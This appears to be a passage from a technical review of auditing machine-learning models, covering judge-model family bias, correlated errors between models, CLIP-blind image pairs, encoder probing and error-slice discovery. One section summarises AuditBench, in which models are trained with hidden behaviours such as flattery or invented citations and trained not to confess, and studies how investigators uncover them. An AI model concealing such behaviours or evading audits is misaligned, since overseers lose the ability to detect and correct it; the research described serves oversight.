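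A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, for 18.5 per cent of pairs. Favouritism probably does not explain all of these changes, since dropping one family from the balanced panel changed up to 13.4 per cent of outcomes. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the winner in 55.4 per cent of cases, which Awuni and colleagues counted as ties. Counting them as ties avoids mistaking a habit of choosing the first answer for family preference, but it also discards any real preference in those cases.

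An auditor that reads a target model's answers could have the same weakness, so it seems sensible to choose one from a different family. The models in this study are old and fairly small, though, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

### Varying the instructions as well as the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one task, the judges were given the correct answers to very difficult questions and marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Each judge was right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time, but they made different kinds of mistake. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 97.2 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 43.2 per cent of gpt-oss 120b's.

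Gemini's leniency could come from family preference or from a general tendency to accept answers. The test can't separate the two because all the answers came from a Gemini model. Accepting a wrong answer is the more damaging mistake in an audit because it hides a failure. Longer and more detailed instructions reduced the share of such mistakes from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent across all ten judges, with no change of family and only a small loss of accuracy.

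In the other task, judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the ratings with human averages. They combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judge designs. *Bias* here is the average amount by which a judge rates too high or too low. Averaging the ratings of three judges that differed only in their model reduced bias by 27.9 per cent for sentiment and 18.6 per cent for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could differ too, the reductions were 37.0 and 34.6 per cent. Two judges gave most of the benefit, and using more than three added little.

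The absolute gains are small, since a single judge was off by only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale. Judges also rated toxicity too high on one of the scales, which ran from −3 to 3, so mixing scales probably helped partly by reducing that scale's influence.

These results are compatible with Kohli's finding that rewording the prompt left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, because the two studies measured different things. Averaging cancels opposite biases, such as when one judge rates everything 0.1 points too high and another 0.1 too low. It can't correct for a failure that both judges miss, which is the kind of error auditors have to worry about.

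In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) also argue for variety and report that the mix of vendors on a panel matters more than its size. Their system can reduce the weight of any judge that disagrees with the rest. This removes broken judges without needing correct answers, but in an audit it would also reduce the weight of the only auditor to notice a real failure.

### Models from different families that err alike

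Choosing an auditor by family makes sense only if family is a good predictor of which errors two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance.

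They then used regression to see what predicts this agreement. The table gives the added agreement in percentage points. The last row adds the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

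For the open models on HuggingFace, family matters at least as much as accuracy in predicting how often two models make the same mistakes. On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy matters about six times as much as sharing a company. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

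Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give the correct option average probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every question has $k$ options, then

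$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/9 = 0.644. If they actually agree 75 per cent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.30. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and identical models that are certain of their answers score 1.

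Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after accounting for accuracy. They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for this trend.

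If this trend continues, using an auditor from another model family will help less as auditors improve. But the evidence comes from models released by early 2025. The three 2026 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had more strongly correlated errors than those in Kohli's older panel, which would fit the trend, but the tasks were different. Here too, faulty answer keys could produce some of the pattern.

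Neither measure can replace a direct count of the failures that both auditors miss. Two auditors might have only one failure in a hundred that they both miss, and give the same wrong explanation for it. They would agree on every shared error but still make an excellent pair, because at least one of them would catch each of the other 99 failures.

### Open-ended audits

All of these studies tested models on given items, not in an open-ended search. If a second auditor reads a report that attributes the bicycle detector's errors to darkness, it can check that claim carefully and still never consider a tint as the cause.

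Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended audits of language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 target models from a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess.

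The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then listed ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess matched that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each combination of target and tool set.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. This tool had a helper model write 20 or 100 varied text openings at a time, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Without the helper, the investigator could still write openings itself, but it did no better than with chat and never tried the technique in two thirds of runs. The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 22.5-point gain came from a larger and more varied set of inputs, with no second model family involved.

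Other tools made the audit worse. One altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. This was partly because the altered target admitted to faults it didn't have and the investigator pursued them. The benefits also depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. For targets that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse.

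Averages hide some useful differences between tools. Petri, an automated system, held about 318 conversations with each target, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious. Overall success was slightly lower than with chat alone, at 30.9 per cent, but the two approaches found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
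| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Across these two behaviours, each approach succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Running both separately and keeping all the guesses would succeed at least 79 per cent of the time, but it would take twice the investigator's effort and produce twice as many guesses to check. The contrast between the approaches is especially large on these two behaviours, so the average gain would be smaller. Giving one investigator both sources was not equivalent to pooling the guesses. Investigators with Petri summaries could still chat with the target, but those that read the summaries asked it only about a third as many questions.

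AuditBench used only one investigator model, so it doesn't show whether investigators from different families would complement each other in this way. Claude models also wrote the training material and conducted and scored the Petri conversations, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect several stages. Dong pooled readings by models from several families, but each model was checking a piece of code it had been given. None of the studies discussed here measured the pooled findings of auditors from several families in an open-ended search.

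A second model family might also help with interpretation. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly. The investigators read the summaries but mistook the behaviour for sycophancy.

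## Comparing an image-text encoder with an image-only encoder

Auditors from different companies may depend on the same kind of image encoder. A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about pictures or writes captions for them, usually has three parts. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the text. When *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) appeared, most open-source vision-language models used CLIP as the encoder. If CLIP gives two different photographs almost the same numbers, every captioner built on it will have trouble distinguishing them, regardless of who trained the language model.

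Comparing captioners is therefore a poor way to find such photographs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* instead compares CLIP, an encoder that learned from captioned images, with DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images alone.

### How captions shape an embedding

In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions and has to match them up. For image $i$, training minimises

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(x_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(x_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

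where $x_i$ is the embedding of the image, $t_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption and further from the other captions. A second formula does the same for each caption against all the images.

Suppose one photograph shows a dog facing left, another shows a dog facing right, and both have the caption "a dog on a lawn". CLIP's training doesn't reward it for giving them different embeddings. CLIP may still encode the direction as a by-product, but its training does little to make the difference large. DINOv2 learns by matching altered crops of the same picture and filling in hidden patches, so its training doesn't depend on what people write about an image.

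### 150 pairs that CLIP nearly merges

*Eyes Wide Shut?* searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper calls these *CLIP-blind pairs*. People then inspected the pairs, identified what CLIP had missed, and wrote simple two-option questions about it, such as which way a dog is facing. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

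GPT-4 then sorted the questions into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of particular features, the state of an object (such as whether a flag is blowing), quantity, relative position, colour and appearance, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. This method therefore uses language at a late stage. GPT-4 might have overlooked a pattern, but the pairs showing it and the human descriptions of those pairs would still exist.

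Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly, making about 13 errors each, so they got at least 91 per cent of the pairs right. GPT-4V, the strongest OpenAI model at the time, got 38.7 per cent of the pairs right, and most of the other models scored below chance. GPT-4V's score changed little when the options were reordered (40.3 per cent) or relabelled (37.3 per cent), so the format of the questions doesn't explain the result.

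Newer models do much better. The table, in per cent, combines these results with scores from *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026).

| | Questions correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-4V | not reported | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.7 | 77.3 |
| Four people | 95.7 | at least 91 |

*Visual-OPSD* (2026) reports similar figures of 86.3 for GPT-5 and 84.7 for GPT-4o, apparently scored per question. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, so the remaining gap may now be smaller. The benchmark has been public since January 2024, so some of the improvement could also come from models having trained on it.

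The researchers chose these pairs to confuse one particular version of CLIP, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about a newer encoder's blind spots. An audit would need to repeat the search with the encoder its own captioner uses.

Larger CLIP models did not solve the problem. The researchers tested ten encoders of this type on 15 pairs for each of the nine patterns, asking them to match each image to its description. The original CLIP matched 19.3 per cent of the pairs, the best encoder 39.3 per cent, and one with more than five billion parameters 33.3 per cent. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two patterns (colour and appearance, and the state of objects). *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that one pair is worth 6.67 percentage points within a pattern, so the results for single patterns are rough.

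### The same search on sentences

The idea came from MultiMon, an earlier system for text that Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) describe in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. MultiMon looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder treats as almost the same but a separate language encoder, DistilRoBERTa, does not. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". An image generator that relies on CLIP will tend to draw the same picture for both.

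MultiMon takes the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is below 0.7. A language model then describes general types of failure in these pairs and writes new examples of each. GPT-4 found 14 types, including negation, quantity and spatial relations. When Tong and colleagues tested the new examples on five image generators, the generators made errors on 80.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 20.5 per cent for a baseline.

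They also asked language models to name CLIP's failures without showing them any pairs, and the models named only 2 of the 14. This is good evidence that an auditor does better when it starts from numerically selected examples than when it has to think of the failures itself. But the last step still depends on which language model is used. Given pairs from the same sources, Claude v1.3 found 11 types of failure and GPT-3.5 found 8.

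The test of the ten larger encoders requires an encoder to match images with text, and MultiMon's results show that CLIP's text encoder has trouble with quantity and spatial relations. Some of the errors in that test may therefore come from how CLIP encodes the description, even if its image embedding contains the right information.

### What the pairs reveal to an audit

The pairs can expose a blind spot that several captioners share, because the search doesn't use a captioner. *Eyes Wide Shut?* checked whether models inherit CLIP's weaknesses by comparing scores across the nine patterns. CLIP's scores correlated at 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5's and 0.71 with InstructBLIP's, and both models use CLIP-type encoders. But CLIP's scores also correlated at 0.79 with those of Google's Bard and 0.72 with Gemini's, both closed models, and at 0.31 with GPT-4V's. With only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.71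 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some patterns may also just be hard for every model.

The search can't find a difference that neither encoder represents, and the green tint from the city's faulty camera could be one. DINOv2's training randomly changes the colours of the crops it has to match, which encourages it to ignore overall colour. It may well be less sensitive than CLIP to a faint tint. If so, the tinted photographs would never be close in CLIP and far apart in DINOv2, as the search requires.

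The thresholds may also prevent the search from revealing the tint. The search needs a tinted and an untinted photograph with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. If the cameras are at ten different places, such a pair may not exist, because the background changes with the camera.

Many of the differences the search finds will not affect the target model's performance. CLIP may confuse bicycles facing left with bicycles facing right, but the detector might recognise both equally well. Before reporting a failure, the city would have to sort a larger set of photographs by direction and compare the detector's miss rates. This step was simpler in *Eyes Wide Shut?* because the models under test used CLIP or could be questioned directly about the pairs.

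Both encoders have to process every image once, and the search then compares pairs. With $n$ images there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 499,500 for the city's 1,000 photographs and about 820 billion for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Each comparison is a short calculation, and a nearest-neighbour index can skip most of them. For a small audit, the human work probably takes longer than the computation. At two minutes per pair, reading 150 pairs takes five hours, and checking the differences against the target takes longer. *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't report how many pairs people read and rejected, so its rate of false leads is unknown.

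### Where the information is lost

*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes the models' errors mainly to the encoder. Later research suggests that the errors often come from the language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) argue that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret what the encoder supplies. On their six visual tasks, the models often performed at chance even though the researchers could extract the right information from the encoders.

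Grouping images by their embeddings might recover a detail that the caption omits, but only if the encoder captured it. If it didn't, the audit needs a different encoder.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each happens. They took 6,074 photographs in which people had labelled the objects, and asked two models about the colour, material or shape of an object. The models were LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has its own. For each wrong answer, they used a *probe*, a small separate model, to check whether the correct answer was present in the internal representation of the image:

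1. Take the representation of each image patch at each layer of the language model. These patches come before the question in the input, so they contain information from the image only.
2. Use the language model's output layer to convert each representation into a ranking of words.
3. For a yellow car, measure how often "yellow" ranks above the other colours in the patches that show the car.
4. Give these scores to a classifier that has learned from labelled examples which scores indicate that an attribute is present. A similar probe checks for the object itself.

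The probe found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. A probe can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, $q$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $r$ the chance that it finds nothing when the evidence really is absent. Errors without evidence contribute $(1-\mu)r$ to $q$, so

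$$(1-\mu)\,r \le q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{r}$$

Nobody can observe $r$ directly. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing, assuming that $r$ is at least this high. For LLaVA, $q$ is 0.156 and the published bound is $\mu \ge 0.775$, which implies that $r$ is about 0.69. For Qwen, the bound is $\mu \ge 0.610$. The assumption could fail if the probe guesses "yellow" from the outline of a banana, because the noise hides the outline as well as the colour.

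An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues offers some independent support. They increased the language model's attention to the relevant object, which left most errors in place but corrected 25.2 per cent of those in which the probe had found evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

These results don't contradict *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which deliberately selected images that CLIP has trouble separating, whereas Veikherman and colleagues asked about ordinary properties of ordinary objects. Two images can also have similar overall embeddings but differ in the patch representations that a vision-language model receives. Even embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, which may be enough for a probe to distinguish them.

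Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied the question by testing the models' behaviour. They gave four open-weight models 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. To test recognition, they asked each model whether the picture showed the correct subject and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. If a model recognised the subject but answered the original question incorrectly, they repeated the question with the subject's name in it. The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of all questions.

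| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognised, but wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Recognised, and right only with the name | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |

The last row is closest to the pattern in *Encoded but Unused*: the model recognises the subject and has the fact, but doesn't connect them. In the middle row, the model probably lacks the fact, which a better encoder can't supply. The top row is ambiguous, because the encoder may have missed the distinguishing details or the language model may lack the name. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the encoder contains the answer, but it shows that most errors occur after recognition.

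One of its probes is more relevant to the faulty camera. Vo and colleagues blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded some images until the model no longer recognised the subject. The probe used the image representations to distinguish these images from clear pictures of unfamiliar subjects, scoring 97.0 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for guessing. So the representations contain information about image quality, although this damage was much more severe than a faint tint.

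### Details that have no name

The probe in *Encoded but Unused* looks for words, so an audit can't use it to test for a property that has no convenient name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such properties in *VLMs Need Words*. They marked a point on an object in one photograph and asked models to choose the matching point from four options in another. Some points had names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For comparison, they also matched the points by the similarity of the model's internal representations, without asking it for an answer. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in per cent, using the better of its direct and step-by-step answers.

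| | Model's answer | Internal representations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Invented shapes | 57.1 | 86.1 | 29.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on the invented shapes from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent, partly because the model described the shapes incorrectly. Teaching it arbitrary names for the shapes improved its performance. The gap between the representation and the text was largest where words were lacking, which supports grouping images before naming what they share. The comparison somewhat favoured the representations, because Shahgir and colleagues reported the best layer for each task and supplied the locations of the points.

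Information about quantities can be lost in the same way. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a textured surface. Vision-language models did badly when asked about slant, although a probe on one model's encoder explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in optical slant.

### When an embedding is enough for clustering

A successful probe does not guarantee a useful cluster. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the embedding space to look along, whereas a clustering program usually relies on overall distance. Suppose that a tint shifts an embedding by $d$ along one direction, and that the embeddings of both tinted and untinted photographs have total variance $V$. The average squared distance between two photographs is

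$$2V \text{ within a group}, \qquad 2V + d^2 \text{ between groups}$$

If $V$ is 100, $d$ is 2 and the standard deviation along the tint's direction is 0.5, the groups are four standard deviations apart in that direction. A probe with a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 98 per cent of the photographs correctly if the values follow a normal distribution. But the average squared distance rises only from 200 to 204, so a clustering program would probably group the photographs by street or weather instead.

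Ramos and colleagues found camera traces that influenced distance in CLIP's embedding space, but it is less certain whether one faulty sensor would have the same effect.

If the information is missing from the embedding, adding a second encoder can help, but it may make other abilities worse. *Eyes Wide Shut?* mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA and retrained it. With 75 per cent DINOv2, LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5 to 18.7 per cent, while its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the scores were 13.4 and 68.5. Alternating the two encoders' features instead of adding them raised MMVP to 16.7 without reducing the instruction score, but doubled the number of image tokens the language model had to process. In the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the same technique gained only 3.3 points, or five of MMVP's 150 pairs.

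## Grouping errors before naming them

A faint tint in a photograph may barely change the distances between embeddings, but auditors can also use a record of which photographs the target got wrong. Several slice-discovery methods use both kinds of information. They look for groups of inputs that lie close together and contain many errors, and add any description in words only after forming the groups. *CB-SLICE* tested ordinary K-means clustering, which ignores the errors, and Domino, which models them, on four datasets with known error slices. K-means never scored above 0.21 in precision at 10, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86.

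### A benchmark of planted failures

dcbench is a public benchmark of trained classifiers whose error slices are known. It grew out of the evaluation in *Domino*, for which the developers trained 1,235 classifiers to do badly on chosen slices of photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They started from collections in which people had already labelled many properties, such as the 40 attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They then altered the training data in one of three ways:

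- **Rare slice:** one subclass makes up only 1 to 10 per cent of its class, so the classifier sees few examples of it.
- **Correlation slice:** the right answer goes together with another property, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The classifier can then rely on that property, as the pneumothorax classifier relied on the chest tube.
- **Noisy-label slice:** between 1 and 30 per cent of one subclass has the wrong label.

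A trained classifier entered the evaluation only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere.

A slice-discovery method uses validation images, their correct classes and the classifier's predictions to learn a rule that scores how strongly any image belongs to each group. The evaluation applies the rule to separate test images and calculates precision at 10. According to dcbench's *Tasks* page, the benchmark also supplies the classifier, its activations and CLIP embeddings, but the page lists true slice labels only for the test images.

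A classifier may also fail on slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Domino's evaluation therefore includes a second set of tests with simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the planted slice are random. Still, every slice in the benchmark is an attribute or category that people had already named. A high score shows that a method can recover nameable groups without being told the names, which is easier than finding a tint that nobody has noticed.

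### Domino: embeddings, labels and predictions together

Domino embeds each image with CLIP or a medical equivalent, and then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group $S_j$ has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. The fitting procedure maximises

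$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. Domino used 10. Suppose the target misses a bicycle, and it answers "no bicycle" for 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The prediction term then favours group A by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. An embedding with 128 numbers can easily favour one group over another by as much, so with a small $\gamma$ the errors would have little effect on the grouping.

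Domino fits 25 groups and reports those in which the predictions differ most from the correct labels. In the city's case, the prediction term would help separate missed bicycles from detected ones. But all 75 misses have the same label and the same prediction, so only the embedding can separate the 30 tinted ones from the other 45.

Domino uses words only in its last step. It averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For medical data, they came from doctors' reports.

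### Choosing a group by loss and connectedness

Domino encourages coherent groups indirectly, through the shape of its mixture model. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) make coherence part of the quantity they maximise. They call their method Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD).

MCSD first builds a graph of nearest neighbours. If image $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in the embedding space, then $q_{ij}=1$, and otherwise $q_{ij}=0$. Each image also has a loss $l_i$, which is large when the target is confidently wrong. MCSD gives every image a weight $w_i$ and solves

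$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{i} w_i\Big(l_i+\lambda\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,w_j\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i} w_i\le \alpha n,\qquad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

The $l_i$ term rewards errors, and the $q_{ij}$ term rewards connections between chosen images. The constraint limits the group to a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ images. Every image has exactly $k$ outgoing connections, so each connection that stays inside the group means one fewer leading out. The method therefore also favours groups with few connections to the rest of the data.

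In a small example with six photographs of bicycles, A to F, $k=2$ and the group has room for three photographs. A, B and C lie close together, and so do D, E and F, so each photograph's two nearest neighbours are the others in its cluster. The target fails to recognise A, B and C, whose losses are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. D has a loss of 2.0, perhaps because its label is wrong. The target recognises E and F, whose losses are 0.1 and 0.2.

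| Photographs chosen | Total loss | Connections | Score at $\lambda=0$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 3.9 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| A, B, C | 2.7 | 6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| D, E, F | 2.3 | 6 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

With $\lambda=0$, the method selects the three photographs with the largest losses, including the unrelated photograph D. With $\lambda=1$, it selects the three misses that belong together. But D, E and F score almost as high, though only one of them is a miss, and the method would select them if D's loss were 2.5. A large $\lambda$ can therefore produce a coherent group on which the target mostly succeeds. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the group's accuracy to be at least 15 points below average.

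The weights can also be fractions. The longer preprint, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), argues that some best solution uses only weights of 0 and 1, provided that $\alpha n$ is a whole number and the images can be ordered with no two consecutive ones connected. The toy example is a counterexample. It meets both conditions (the order A, D, B, E, C, F works), but at $\lambda=0.3$ weights of only 0 and 1 score at most 4.5, while a weight of 1 for D and two thirds for each of A, B and C scores 4.6. This probably matters little in practice, since MCSD keeps only the images with the largest weights.

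*Manifold compactness* is the average number of connections per image within a group. A, B and C score 2, the maximum when $k=2$. Yu and colleagues propose it as a measure of coherence that needs no slice labels, and in their tests it usually ranked methods in the same order as precision. But it measures closeness in one embedding, so it doesn't show whether a person would see what the images share.

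### Four methods on the same benchmark

Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. Spotlight, from *The Spotlight* (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), searches an embedding space for a compact region with the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size. PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb and colleagues, 2022), compresses the target model's representation to two dimensions, adds the target's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to the result.

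They used the 886 classifiers available in dcbench's public repository, all trained on CelebA or ImageNet. The table shows precision at 10 as a percentage.

| | Correlation (520) | Rare (118) | Noisy labels (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

On average, about five or six of the ten images that MCSD ranked highest belonged to the planted slice. Yu and colleagues scored each method only on the slice where the classifier did worst, because they found that classifiers did better than average on some of the supposed error slices.

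The methods rank differently on different tests. Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark called SpotCheck from synthetic pictures of shapes, in which a classifier has to detect whether a square is present. They planted failures by mislabelling training images with certain combinations of features. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a version of SpotCheck, PlaneSpot recovered 85 per cent of the planted failures, Spotlight 79 per cent and Domino 64 per cent. PlaneSpot had come last on dcbench. One possible reason for the difference is that Yu and colleagues gave the competing methods CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot is designed to use the target model's own representation.

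Sorting images only by correct and predicted label can also work well. In the Domino paper, this baseline beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices in photographs. If a classifier relies heavily on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax, most of the cases it misses will lack a tube, so a list of those misses already resembles the slice.

Precision at 10 can also overstate how much of a group belongs to a true slice. In one of the *CB-SLICE* tests, on photographs of birds against land or water, Domino scored 0.53, but only 5 per cent of all the images in the matching groups belonged to the true slices. Someone might see the pattern in the ten highest-ranked images but would probably miss it in a random thirty.

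### X-rays, driving scenes and toxic comments

Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on data without planted failures. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for the driving scenes, where it shows average precision. Missed objects and false detections both lower this score.

| | Overall | Group found | What the group shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ill patients | 45.5 | 31.5 | Frontal views |
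| Chest X-rays, healthy patients | 91.0 | 63.3 | Views from the left side |
| Driving scenes, pedestrians | 71.4 | 53.8 | Night |
| Driving scenes, traffic lights | 69.2 | 57.3 | Night |
| Toxic comments | 61.2 | 25.2 | Mostly favourable to minorities |
| Harmless comments | 90.9 | 60.8 | Not described |

The X-ray groups are the clearest gain over a language-first audit that uses a general-purpose captioner, because the captioner produced nonsense on X-rays. The groups alone don't prove that the angle of the X-ray causes the errors, but a retraining experiment in the preprint gives better evidence. When Yu and colleagues added more images of the two views, accuracy on the worst-performing labelled group rose from 40.3 to 70.1 per cent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 50.0 per cent.

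The driving result is useful but not surprising, since a language-first audit would probably have suggested darkness too. It mainly shows that MCSD works on object detection, unlike Domino and PlaneSpot, which need a classifier's class probabilities.

For the toxic comments, ChatGPT supplied the description. Yu and colleagues gave it ten comments from the group and ten from all the toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. It replied that the group contained detailed discussions critical of conservatism and in defence of marginalised people. Yu and colleagues checked the comments and concluded that the classifier tends to treat praise of minorities as harmless even when the comment is toxic. However, ChatGPT's description doesn't fit all ten comments, since one mocks the intelligence of a leader of "libs" and doesn't criticise conservatism.

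A fourth case is closer to a failure that nobody had listed. On CelebA, a classifier correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the people who were not blond, but only 75.7 per cent of those in the group that MCSD found. These were women photographed in what looked like a last-century style. None of CelebA's 40 attributes describes this, so comparing accuracy across the labelled attributes could not have revealed the failure.

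### Finding a slice and naming it

In its original evaluation, Domino identified 36 per cent of the 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35 per cent of settings. These two percentages measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that almost nothing is lost in the naming step.

The 36 per cent is the share of slices, across photographs, X-rays and brain recordings, for which Domino returned a sufficiently precise group. The naming test covered only photographs and counted settings in which the top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym, whether or not the group was precise. Even if only four in ten images in a group belong to the slice, the group's average embedding may still match the right word.

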